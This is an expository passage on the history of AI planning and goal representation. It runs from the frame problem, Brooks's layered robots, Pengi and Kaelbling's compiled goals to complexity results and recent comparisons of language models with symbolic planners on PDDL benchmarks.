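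Dreyfus turned to Walter Freeman's model of smell in rabbits for a mechanism. When a rabbit sniffs, activity across its olfactory bulb settles into one of several learned patterns. Freeman held that the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as something to eat, and that learning a new smell alters all the other patterns. Dreyfus suggested adding reinforcement learning, in which an animal or a program learns from reward. As the rabbit approaches a carrot, its brain would check only whether the reward it expects is still as high as before, and "There need be no expectation of a goal state". An expected reward is a quantity and doesn't describe an outcome, so this rabbit would have no explicit goal.

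Wheeler accepts much of this but doesn't want to give up representations altogether. He separates the problem of acting sensibly within one context from that of moving between contexts. For the first, he points to Barbara Webb's robot model of how a female cricket finds a mate. The cricket turns towards the ear that is vibrating more strongly, and two of its nerve cells respond properly only to the rhythm of its own species' song. Other sounds don't have the right effect on its movements, so it never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones.

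Another of Wheeler's examples is a robot that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. Before each movement it combines the direction of the light with a map of the obstacles it has just detected. It therefore uses representations, but only brief ones made for the job at hand. Wheeler hopes that systems whose many parts continuously affect one another will be able to move between contexts, but this is more a direction for research than a solution. Dreyfus objected that any representation, however modest, brings back the question of when it is relevant. But his own alternative was hardly closer to working. He said it would need a detailed model of a human body with human needs and desires, and he thought nobody had a chance of building one.

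McCarthy had less patience with the wider problem. His *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985) proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow version, which he considered "essentially solved" by nonmonotonic reasoning. That judgment was premature, since Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem the following year. McCarthy liked McDermott's name, the "prediction problem", for the wider version.

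He also thought the walking encyclopedia was a poor comparison, because an encyclopedia has no mechanism for acting on what it contains. He wanted a program whose goals and policies were all sentences, and whose actions followed from those sentences by reasoning. He admitted that no such program existed. Programs like STRIPS worked, when they did, because people had debugged the particular facts they contained, and adding another true fact could make them draw false conclusions. (He agreed with most of the rest of Dennett's paper, apart from the mayonnaise in a turkey sandwich.)

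### Was the stored goal at fault?

One reading of this history blames only handwritten knowledge of the world. The narrow frame problem fits this reading well. In the telephone proof and the Yale shooting problem, the desired outcome was clear, but the prediction of what would be true at the end was wrong. Replacing the goal formula would have fixed neither problem.

A stored goal can even help a system judge relevance. Shanahan describes a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The important consequence is that it can now fill the cup if its job is to make tea, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters more. A system that can read its goal can use it to decide which consequences to work out, much as STRIPS considered only operators that might supply a missing fact.

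R1's plan got the battery out of the room, so it succeeded if its goal formula required nothing more. The designers could have added that the battery must be undamaged, and then they might have thought of protecting the robot and anyone standing in the corridor. Writing a goal that covers everything its author cares about is much like listing every effect of an action. The frame problem therefore has some bearing on explicit goals, since a short goal is safe only when something else in the system accounts for what the goal leaves out.

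On the other reading, Dreyfus's, the stored goal was part of the mistake. His regress argument is a serious objection to a program that uses stored rules to select stored facts, but it is much weaker against a trained network, whose weights can determine which information has an effect without any rule to look up. Such a network might still store a goal. For instance, the coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied found the next task in its prompt without a programmed rule for picking the right line. It combined a learned judgement of relevance with an explicit goal, though choosing among a few listed tasks is far easier than the open-ended problem that worried Fodor.

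Dreyfus's other evidence is how skilled action feels. Dennett's paper offers a good reply, that people are aware of only the top layer of what goes on in their heads. A driver's brain may be using a description of the destination even when the driver isn't thinking about it. The cricket is better evidence because its mechanism is known, at least in the robot version, and it finds a mate with no stored description of one. But it would fail the replacement test, because nobody could set it to look for water without rebuilding it. So the cricket shows that some tasks don't need an explicit goal, but leaves open what happens in a system that has to take on many different tasks.

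In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes considered another route to AI, letting programs evolve by simulated natural selection until they became intelligent. They thought it might work but called it "a dangerous procedure", because a program that its designer didn't understand might get out of control. They preferred a program whose goals were all written in a formal language. Modern training resembles the route they rejected in that people don't have to write the frame axioms or the goal formula. Since both requirements disappeared together, the success of trained systems can't by itself show which one held the planners back.

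## Pengi, Brooks's robots and compiled goals: acting without a stored goal

During the 1980s several researchers designed systems entirely by hand, without training, that stored no goal. Their main complaint was that planners were too slow. STRIPS had needed a minute or two to plan a few steps, which is too long for a robot when somebody walks into its path. They also thought planners chose between the wrong kinds of action. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, pointed out that many of a robot's decisions are more like setting the left wheel's velocity to 200 than going through door 4, and that designers rarely know the exact effects of such small actions in advance.

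### Brooks's layered robots

Shakey's vision, world model, planner and motor routines were connected in series, so the robot could do nothing useful until all of them worked. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the software by behaviour instead. In his design, which he called the subsumption architecture, each layer connected sensors to motors and added a behaviour to those of the layers below it.

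Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers. The bottom layer kept it from hitting things. It treated each obstacle the sonar detected as a force pushing the robot away, which was stronger for closer obstacles, and moved the robot in the direction of the total force. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. The middle layer made Allen wander by picking a new heading every ten seconds or so, and the top layer looked for a distant open space and steered towards it.

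The layers consisted of small modules joined by wires, with no shared memory. A higher layer took control by tapping into a wire in a lower one. When the middle layer picked a heading, for example, a module called Avoid combined it with the forces from nearby obstacles and sent the result down the wire to the motors. This message briefly replaced the bottom layer's own command, a mechanism Brooks called suppression. A wire could also block a message without replacing it, which he called inhibition. When the messages from above stopped, the bottom layer's commands got through again. The bottom layer ran all the time and needed no information about the layers above it.

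With only the bottom layer running, Allen sat in an open space until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. With all three layers running, it headed for the far side of the room, went around people who stepped in front of it and kept going. Anyone watching would have said that it wanted to get there, and in this case it did have a small explicit goal, which lasted for one trip. A module in the top layer stored an angle and a distance to travel, and compared them with the robot's measured movement.

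*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Herbert, a later robot that wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviours did not send each other messages. One drove the robot until its arm was lined up with a can-shaped object. When the wheels stopped, the arm's behaviours moved the hand until it had a finger on either side of the can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and then the arm pulled back. If a person put a can between the fingers, Herbert took it in the same way.

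No part of Herbert stored a description of a collected can. Brooks wrote that "seemingly goal-directed behavior" emerged in his robots from simpler behaviours that were not directed at goals. According to *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of this work, he later complained that critics thought he opposed all internal representation. He allowed partial models of the world but rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine".

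### Pengi and the bee chasing it

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried a similar idea on a video game called Pengo. According to Spector's *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide.

A STRIPS-style planner would name every bee and block, using names such as BEE4 or BLOCK57, and record where each one was. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that needed no such model. The program identified things by their role in what the penguin was doing, with descriptions such as "the bee chasing me". If a different bee took up the chase, the description and every rule that used it applied to that bee instead. Agre called these descriptions deictic, a linguist's term for words like "this" and "here", whose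 reference depends on who uses them and where.

Pengi's visual system had a handful of markers that it could place on objects in the scene. A circuit moved the markers and chose the penguin's next action from what they showed. A rule might be to kick the block beside the penguin if the bee chasing it is in line with that block. The penguin might dodge behind a block and then kick it at a bee, and Pengi could produce this apparent two-step plan by choosing one action at a time. Agre and Chapman called the result "complex, apparently planful activity". Surviving and killing bees were compiled goals, because the programmers had them in mind when they chose the rules.

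### Compiling a goal into a circuit

Brooks, Agre and Chapman had to work out by hand which rules would serve their purposes. At SRI, where Shakey was built, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling wanted a compiler to do much of this work. They began with a theory of knowledge called situated automata, in which a wire in a circuit carries the information that a door is open if the wire is on only when the door is open. The designer can state and prove this in logic, but the circuit doesn't have to contain the statement or the proof.

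Kaelbling's language, Gapps, did something similar for goals. The designer could write three basic kinds of goal: do(a) to perform an action, ach(p) to make a condition true, and maint(p) to keep it true. The designer also wrote reduction rules, which replaced a goal with simpler ones, and the compiler applied them until only actions were left.

Suppose a robot should drive to its charging dock, so its goal is ach(at(DOCK)). It has three outputs, which are the speeds of its two wheels and whatever it says aloud. The rule for reaching a place comes from Kaelbling, slightly simplified, and the other two fill in the details:

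- ach(at(p)): if the robot isn't facing p, then ach(facing(p)); otherwise ach(moved-toward(p)).
- ach(facing(p)): set the left wheel to −100 and the right wheel to 100.
- ach(moved-toward(p)): if the robot is near p, set both wheels to 0; otherwise set both to 200.

The compiler matches the goal with the first rule and replaces p with DOCK. This gives it two smaller goals, one for when the robot isn't facing the dock and one for when it is. It reduces the goal of facing the dock to two wheel commands. Each of these fills in one output and leaves the others blank, and because they don't conflict, the compiler merges them into a single action. It treats the third rule in the same way, and attaches to each action the conditions under which that action applies. The result is a list of conditions and actions:

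| Condition | Left wheel | Right wheel | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not facing the dock | −100 | 100 | anything |
| Facing the dock and near it | 0 | 0 | anything |
| Facing the dock and not near it | 200 | 200 | anything |

The compiler turns this list into a circuit that checks the conditions many times a second and outputs the action for the first one that holds. It has to put something in the speech column, so it picks an arbitrary value. (A designer who wants a quiet robot has to ask for one.)

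The circuit no longer contains the formula ach(at(DOCK)). It does test the dock's direction and distance, but a robot that keeps away from the dock could use the same tests, with its wheels set to reverse when the dock is near and stop when it isn't. The tests therefore carry information about where the dock is without marking it as a place to reach.

Compiled goals can also produce behaviour that looks like weighing one aim against another. Kaelbling describes a robot that should avoid crashing, get a block into room 3 and avoid bothering people, in that order of priority. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it asks somebody to move the block, even though this bothers them. The compiler settled the order of priority beforehand, and the robot only carries out the action for the first condition that holds.

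This method still required a good deal of foresight from the designer. If a robot has to fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms, merging the rules for each tool leaves no action that fits both. The designer has to add a rule to fetch the nearer tool first and hold on to it while getting the other. Kaelbling proved that every action in a compiled program "leads to" the goal, but for goals of achievement this means only that the action is consistent with reaching the goal eventually. Whether the robot makes progress depends on the designer's rules.

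### Ginsberg's count

Marcel Schoppers proposed that a program work out in advance what to do in every possible situation, so the robot would only have to look up its current one. He called this a universal plan. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans would be impossibly large.

He imagined a robot with n sensors, each on or off, so it can be in 2ⁿ situations. If its only decision is whether to act, a universal plan is a list of 2ⁿ yes-or-no answers. Three sensors give 8 situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible plans. If the number of separate on-or-off actions is a, there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans.

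Ginsberg then counted circuits. A gate with two inputs can be any of 16 types. A circuit of g gates has 2g gate inputs and a outputs to connect, and each can be connected to any of g + n signals. There can't be a circuit for every plan unless

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) ≥ (2^a)^(2^n)

With one action, taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into

4g + (2g + 1) × log₂(g + n) ≥ 2^n

| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed, roughly |
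|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 15 billion |

Ginsberg puts the required circuit size "on the order of" 2ⁿ. The inequality allows somewhat smaller circuits, but adding ten sensors still multiplies the size by several hundred. Accepting slightly wrong actions doesn't reduce the size much, because the table already assumes the simplest possible decision.

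Ginsberg made the same point with examples. Nine lettered blocks can be stacked in 9! = 362,880 orders, and only one spells "fruitcake". A chess player who sees a way to win the opponent's queen can put off thinking about other replies until they happen, whereas a universal plan has to include an answer to every reply, good or bad. Ginsberg accepted that tables of reactions might be fine for walking or for video games, but he thought a system had to do some of its thinking at run time for anything harder.

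In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions. By the same arithmetic, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, and a designer can use it to make the circuit much smaller. Pengi also kept some memory in its visual markers, so it wasn't a pure table from sensor readings to actions.

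To make his case, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that stacks blocks to spell words. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and he shows it solving a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Blockhead marks the block it has to copy, finds another with the same letter, moves any blocks on top of that one to the table and adds it to the new stack. Most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements differ only in ways that don't matter to this procedure. Blockhead is less impressive as a robot, because its visual system took the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Chapman called it a trivial program that he had written in a day.

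Chapman successfully rebuts the counting argument, because showing that most functions need enormous circuits doesn't show that any useful task does. But he doesn't refute Ginsberg's chess example. Somebody has to find the structure of a task before using it, and in some tasks the most efficient way to find the right action may be to work it out at run time. How much training can achieve without this is an empirical question, and chess networks that play well without searching suggest that it can achieve a lot.

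### Tea for the guests

Another objection was that such systems can respond only to what they can perceive. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, disputed Brooks's claim that nearly all human activity, perhaps 97 percent, needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept includes being able to recognize the same property in different things and combine it with other ideas. Someone with the concept of red, for example, can think about red apples and red paint.

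Kirsh thought that people underestimated how much a system could do without concepts. People doing a jigsaw puzzle don't have to look ahead, because they can see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never gets in the way of a later one. When they make tea, they might need only good reactions to pour and stir, but the amount of water and the number of cups depend on how many guests there are, which they can't tell by looking at the kettle. The tray also has to be stable enough to carry to the parlour. Kirsh lists other tasks that need concepts, including predicting what other people will do, preparing for dangers that are still out of sight, making room in a refrigerator for a new pot, and using language.

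Brooks argued in his defence that looking things up in an organized memory and reasoning about them would take too long. Kirsh replied that people choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second when they speak, so using concepts can be fast. Nobody knew how the brain did this, and Kirsh admitted that without timings he could offer only intuitions about other activities.

The tea example shows that some tasks need memory or anticipation, but not that they need a stored goal. A robot could remember the number of guests and still have the goal of serving them compiled into its rules. Kirsh's point about advice is more relevant. People can use a hint in the middle of a task, even from somebody who sees the situation from another angle. "The cups are in the cupboard by the door" is not about anything the listener is looking at or doing, so a system whose descriptions are all like "the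 bee chasing me" has no obvious way to use it. An instruction to do something new raises the same difficulty.

Vera and Herbert Simon, who had built GPS with Newell, argued in *Situated Action* (1993) that symbolic theories could explain quick responses to a changing world, and that new programs like Pengi were still symbol systems. They defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, and Pengi has a pattern that stands for the bee chasing the penguin. Kirsh had said something similar about Brooks's robots, whose wires carry signals that vary with edges and other things in the world. If that is enough for representation, then Brooks's robots have representations too.

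This seems right, but it concerns only how the systems represent the current situation. A signal for a bee that is chasing the penguin doesn't describe an outcome, so Pengi can be a symbol system and still have no explicit goal.

### Looking for the goal

Someone applying the decoding test to the charging robot would find signals for whether the dock is ahead and whether it is near. The signal for being near the dock comes on in just the situation the designer wanted, so it would be easy to mistake for a stored goal. But the robot that keeps away from the dock has the same signal. To tell the two robots apart, the investigator has to trace how the signal affects the wheels.

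The causal test can mislead in a similar way. Forcing the signal for "near the dock" to stay on would make the robot stop in the middle of the floor whenever it faced the dock. Its behaviour depends on the signal, but we would expect the same result if the intervention had changed the robot's information about its position and left its goal unchanged. Similarly, interrupting the beam between Herbert's fingers makes the hand close on nothing, which shows only what triggers the grasp.

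The replacement test shows most clearly what is lost in these designs. To make Herbert collect pens, somebody would have to reprogram several of its behaviours. Chapman conceded that Pengi was specific to its game, didn't improve with practice and couldn't cope with some kinds of new situation. The charging robot is easier to change, since the designer can write ach(at(WORKBENCH)) and recompile. But that formula is in a file at SRI, and the robot itself doesn't use it.

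As a shortcut, an engineer could connect the workbench's direction and distance to the wires that used to carry the dock's, and the circuit would drive to the workbench. This is a narrow kind of replacement, because the circuit can go to any place someone connects to it but can't be told to avoid a place or fetch a saw.

Some systems from the same research reintroduced a stored goal. Toto, another of Brooks's robots, built a map in which each landmark had its own small group of modules, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. When a person chose a destination by pressing buttons, activity spread from that landmark through the links and guided the robot from one place to the next. Toto stored no complete route. It therefore passes the replacement test for places on its map, even though it has no formula and no central planner.

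Blockhead can also take on new goals, despite having only 152 gates. Chapman generalized the problem so that it copies whichever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. Rearranging that stack to spell another word gives Blockhead a new goal without any change to the rest of the system. The goal is described explicitly, but by the blocks on the table rather than by anything stored inside Blockhead.

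Kaelbling dealt with new orders by giving a robot the permanent goal of following them. When told to move, it reads the destination from the command and goes there, and when told to stop, it stops. The destination is an explicit goal that the robot reads at run time. The robot can follow only the kinds of command its designer provided for, but it may be able to serve a great many destinations. She also let a robot follow a plan when it had one and react directly when time was short. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions in a robot that also had to react to events, so a designer who wanted quick reactions didn't have to give up stored goals.

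### One task and many tasks

Herbert shows that purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of a stored goal. It searched cluttered desks, took advantage of lucky accidents and recovered when things moved, all without a description of its goal. If a trained network does the same, that alone is no reason to think it has an explicit goal.

A network that faces one fixed task is much like the charging robot, whose dock never changes. Because the goal is always the same, storing it separately would not improve the network's score. The network would probably have detectors for things that matter to the task, connected to suitable actions, and would probably be unable to serve a different goal. A hard task might still favour search at run time, for the reason Ginsberg gave, but the standard for scoring the options could be fixed in the weights.

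Writing a separate program for each of a thousand destinations would take 3,000 rows like those in the table for the dock. A single program that takes the destination as input needs only three rows and a way to look up where each place is, and it also works for destinations nobody anticipated. A network trained on many tasks, with a signal that indicates which one to do, should therefore tend to develop an internal goal that the rest of the network can use. The tendency may be weak if there are only a few tasks, since the network could learn a separate habit for each and switch between them. Training also doesn't necessarily produce the smallest program, so a network may not develop such a goal even with many tasks.

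The replacement test should then succeed for the kinds of goal that varied during training and fail for the rest. A network that had learned to reach any room in a building might accept a new room as its goal but have no way to represent the goal of keeping a room empty. A goal that stayed the same throughout training could remain compiled, even in a network with an explicit goal for each task. For example, Kaelbling's obedient robot reads each destination from a command, but the goal of following commands is built into its circuit, and no command can replace it.

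## What became of the planners, and why learning took their place

Shakey's designers put a planner in charge of the robot's other programs, and for years many researchers assumed an intelligent agent would need one at its centre. That assumption lost support over the following decades, but planners kept improving. STRIPS took a minute or two to find plans of about five steps. LAMA, a planner from around 2010, can find plans of more than a thousand steps in under half an hour. So poor performance alone doesn't explain why learning took over.

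### How hard planning can be

Two years before Pengi, Chapman was still trying to build a good planner. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985), he recounts trying to copy NOAH, a well-known program. After three failed attempts, he had a version that worked, but he had no idea why. He then wrote a simpler planner, TWEAK, and proved that it would find a plan whenever one existed.

TWEAK was designed for goals that interfere with each other. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is next to them on the table, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. If a planner starts by putting B on C, A ends up under both blocks. If it starts by clearing A and putting it on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. TWEAK leaves the order of its steps open for as long as possible, so it can interleave the steps for the two goals. It moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto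 B.

Like STRIPS, TWEAK needed a fixed list of effects for every action. It couldn't express that a block had room for two others on top, and it too missed side effects. Chapman therefore called it "almost useless as a real-world planner". He also proved that if an action's effects can depend on the situation, even checking whether a fact will hold at some point in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard, which means probably no method can do it quickly in every case.

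Chapman also proved that any computer program can be rewritten as a planning problem that has a solution only if the program eventually stops. No method can determine for every program whether it will stop, so no planner can always tell whether a plan exists. He concluded that "'planning' means 'computation'", and that looking for a single solution to planning made little sense.

That proof needs a world with infinitely many objects. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzes how hard planning is in a finite world. Each fact can be true or false, so the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of facts, as it did with Ginsberg's sensors. Thirty facts give about a billion situations, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

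A program can check whether such a plan exists without storing all of it. To find out whether situation T can be reached from situation S in N steps, it picks a possible halfway situation M and checks whether M can be reached from S, and T from M, in N/2 steps each. It splits those checks the same way until only single steps are left. A billion steps take about 30 rounds of halving, so the program never has to store more than a few dozen situations at once. But it may have to try every situation as the halfway point in every round, which takes an enormous amount of time.

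Bylander proved that planning is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. This remains true even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. (With one of each, the problem is still NP-hard, but Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, report that nobody knows exactly how hard it is.)

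Bylander pointed out that these results hold for reactive planners as well as deliberative ones, whether or not the actions are written down explicitly. Having fewer goals rarely makes planning easier either, because a single goal can expand into many subgoals. A neural network that faced the same range of problems would therefore gain nothing, in the worst case, from not storing a goal.

Typical problems are often much easier than the hardest ones. In block stacking, for example, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up.

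### Faster planners and a spacecraft

In the 1990s researchers found general ways to exploit this kind of structure. Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst's Graphplan builds a layer for each step, listing the facts that could be true by then and the pairs of facts that can't yet be true together. It starts searching for a plan only when a layer contains every part of the goal and no two parts conflict. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman turned planning into a logic problem. Their program writes a formula that can be true only if there is a plan of, say, ten steps, and gives it to a general-purpose solver. If the solver finds no solution, the program tries eleven steps.

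LAMA uses heuristic search, which, like A*, relies on an estimate of the distance still to go. A planner can compute this estimate by ignoring the delete lists, so that actions never make anything false. Suppose Shakey is in R1 and has to switch on a light in R2 and end up back in R1. The real plan takes three steps, because the robot must go to R2, press the switch and return. Without the delete lists, the robot still counts as being in R1 after it goes to R2, so the estimate is two steps. The estimate is fast to compute because, as Bylander showed, checking whether a plan exists is easy when actions need only true facts and never remove any. LAMA also looks for landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as the robot being in R2.

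The planner derives all of this from the goal formula and the list of actions, so nobody has to write a new estimate for each goal. These programs passed the replacement test as easily as STRIPS did, and on much larger problems.

In May 1999, engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave control of the probe Deep Space 1 to a program called Remote Agent in two experiments. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation* describes the program's three parts. A planner took the spacecraft's initial state and a set of flight goals and searched for a schedule of tasks that would achieve them, backtracking when it could not complete a schedule. A second part carried out the tasks, and a third diagnosed faults and worked out how to recover from them. The test met all its objectives, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

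Planners suit spacecraft because the engineers know what every switch and valve does, and no one is there to move things around. No one had a complete description of the offices where the robot Herbert worked, and people there could move things at any time.

### Counting citations

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, measured how the standing of the two traditions changed. They searched the academic database Web of Science and found 106,278 publications on neural networks, using terms such as "deep learning" and "perceptron", and 65,522 on symbolic AI, using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "tree search". For each period, they divided the number of cited publications on neural networks by the number on symbolic AI. Symbolic work was ahead from roughly the mid-1960s to about 1990, and neural networks have been ahead since.

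They also mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors who were often cited in the same papers. An algorithm for finding communities divided the map into two clusters. The change therefore looks more like one community outgrowing another than like researchers changing their minds.

This is good evidence of a shift in the field, but it shows little about planners in particular. A publication on planning counted as symbolic only if it also mentioned logic or matched another search term. The symbolic set also combines expert systems, which consist mostly of handwritten knowledge, with tree search, which needs much less of it. A fall in the set's share therefore can't show whether researchers had given up on expert systems, tree search, or both.

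### Why researchers turned to learning

The effort of writing models by hand was probably the main limit on planners. Shakey needed 170 formulas for a few tidy rooms, and a family kitchen would need far more, with no way to be sure that the list was complete. Remote Agent could rely on a handwritten model because engineers had designed the spacecraft it described. This difficulty is an argument against handwritten knowledge but not against explicit goals, since the goal was usually one of the shortest formulas in the system.

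Weak perception also held planners back, since handwritten vision programs like Shakey's worked badly outside specially painted rooms. But a trained network that recognizes objects could supply a planner with the facts it needs, so this explanation, too, is no evidence that storing explicit goals was the problem.

The computation that search requires seems more damaging to the case for explicit goals, because a system that stores a goal still has to work out how to reach it, whereas training a policy can do most of that work in advance. But compiling a goal into a policy suits only systems whose job never changes, like the charging robot, so the computation counts against explicit goals only in those systems.

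Benchmarks and funding also favoured learning. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin at ImageNet, a contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. That success attracted money and students to learning, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the money. Naming an object doesn't involve choosing a series of actions, so success at such tasks is no evidence for or against learned systems forming explicit goals.

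The remaining explanation is growing computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for it in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), writing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and a method that makes better use of computing power eventually outperforms that system.

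Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation, though people often cite it as an argument for learning over symbolic AI. Its first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, with little learning. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. In Go, success came from combining search with learning from self-play. The other examples, speech recognition and computer vision, involve learning or statistics without a search for actions.

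Sutton wanted people to stop building their ideas about space, objects and other agents into AI systems. He didn't mention goals, and a program that searches needs some way to score its options. By his standard, a planner's search procedure is acceptable because it is a general method that works in any domain, but its list of actions is the sort of human knowledge he wanted to leave out.

Brooks replied within a week in a blog post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity was still essential but now went into designing the networks. His main example was convolution, a design that applies the same small detector all over an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Sutton's essay partly supports the point about design, since it lists convolution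 among the few ideas still built into modern vision networks.

If Brooks is right that engineers had to build in convolution, they might also have to build in a separate place for a network's goal, even if having one would be useful. AlphaZero, for example, learned to judge positions in chess and Go, but people wrote its search procedure.

### The same problems for planners and language models

Planners and language models can now attempt the same problems. Planning researchers write their test problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes objects, actions, a starting state and a goal much as STRIPS did. A program can then check whether a proposed plan works.

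Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues created PlanBench in the early 2020s to test language models in this way. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports that the benchmark includes 500 problems about stacking blocks and 285 about delivering packages. GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, solved only about a third of the block-stacking problems, even though each involved only a few blocks. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast", GPT-4 solved hardly any. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that models struggled to correct their own plans and that writing out their reasoning helped only a little.

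These results are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some had more than 400 blocks to stack or more than 400 lift passengers to deliver. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. LAMA had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core, and its longest plan had 1,438 steps.

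The researchers then replaced every name in the problems with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, which never uses the meanings of the names.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The last row comes from a 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, in which Corrêa and colleagues also tested a stronger planner, Scorpion Maidu. It solved 234 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than that with normal names and came within three of that total with random ones.

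The totals don't show how much the results varied by domain. LAMA solved 34 of the problems about planetary rovers, while GPT-5 solved 14. In a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate, GPT-5 solved all 45 problems and LAMA solved 15. LAMA probably did worse there because of the shortcut of ignoring delete lists. Each spanner works only once and the agent can't walk back for more, but the shortcut treats spanners as reusable, so it gives the planner no reason to collect more than one.

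Language models also need far more computing power than symbolic planners. The GPT-5 runs for the 2025 version cost about $100. Running DeepSeek R1 takes an estimated 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, whereas the planner LAMA had 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

With random names, a model can't rely on knowing that trucks carry packages and has to use the preconditions and effects in the prompt. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 solved at least a quarter fewer problems, so the names had been helping them considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost few solutions overall and solved more of the block-stacking problems (28 instead of 21), though it wrote much longer reasoning.

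Researchers disagree about how much to rename. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 problems that scrambles only the names of objects, turning airplane_1 into air_4f77ec, for example. It keeps the names of actions, on the grounds that changing them would test symbol manipulation rather than planning in natural language. Keeping them is reasonable for judging how useful a model will be, since people describe real tasks in ordinary words. Full renaming is better for testing whether the model can work from the stated rules alone.

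The best models can evidently take a goal formula they have never seen and produce a long plan that satisfies it. Replacing one goal with another is a demanding test, and the models pass it for a large range of goals. But the goal comes from the prompt, and we can't tell from the number of problems solved how a model found its plans. It may have compared alternatives, or it may have learned a good procedure for each kind of problem, such as putting all the blocks on the table first.

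### Language models that write for planners

Other researchers have combined language models with planners. In LLM+P, a system from 2023, a language model translates an English request into PDDL and a planner solves the resulting problem. If the translation is bad, the plan can correctly solve the PDDL problem but fail to do what the person wanted.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tests this step with 90 goals written by a company's employees, most of whom had no experience with PDDL. PDDL can express only 45 of the goals, so the other 45 have no correct formula. Shakey's users also had goals that its formulas couldn't express, but they knew which terms the formulas could use.

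A language model can also write the description of the world. *PDDLCoder* (2026) includes a benchmark in which the model gets a general description of a task, the names of the actions, the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model has to work out what each action requires and what it changes, as Shakey's researchers did by hand.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had earlier used a language model differently, to write the estimate that guides a planner's search. For each domain, the model wrote several candidate estimates as short Python programs, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on practice problems. With these estimates, a simple planner solved more new problems than with the best general-purpose estimates.

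*GenePlan* (2026) has a language model write a complete planning program for each domain, which an evolutionary process then improves over many rounds. On a scale where 1 means that a plan is as good as the reference solution, these programs averaged 0.91 over 240 problems. Fast Downward, a leading conventional planner, averaged 0.93 when given half an hour per problem. The model became much worse at writing working programs when meaningful names were removed from the domain descriptions, which suggests that it was using what it knew about the things named, such as lifts and newspapers, as well as the formal rules.

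In LLM+P, the language model does work that people used to do, but the planner still stores a goal formula and searches for actions that make it true. A system can therefore use much less handwritten knowledge and still have an explicit goal, at least when engineers have built in a place to store one.

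## Leela Chess Zero: search outside the network and look-ahead inside it

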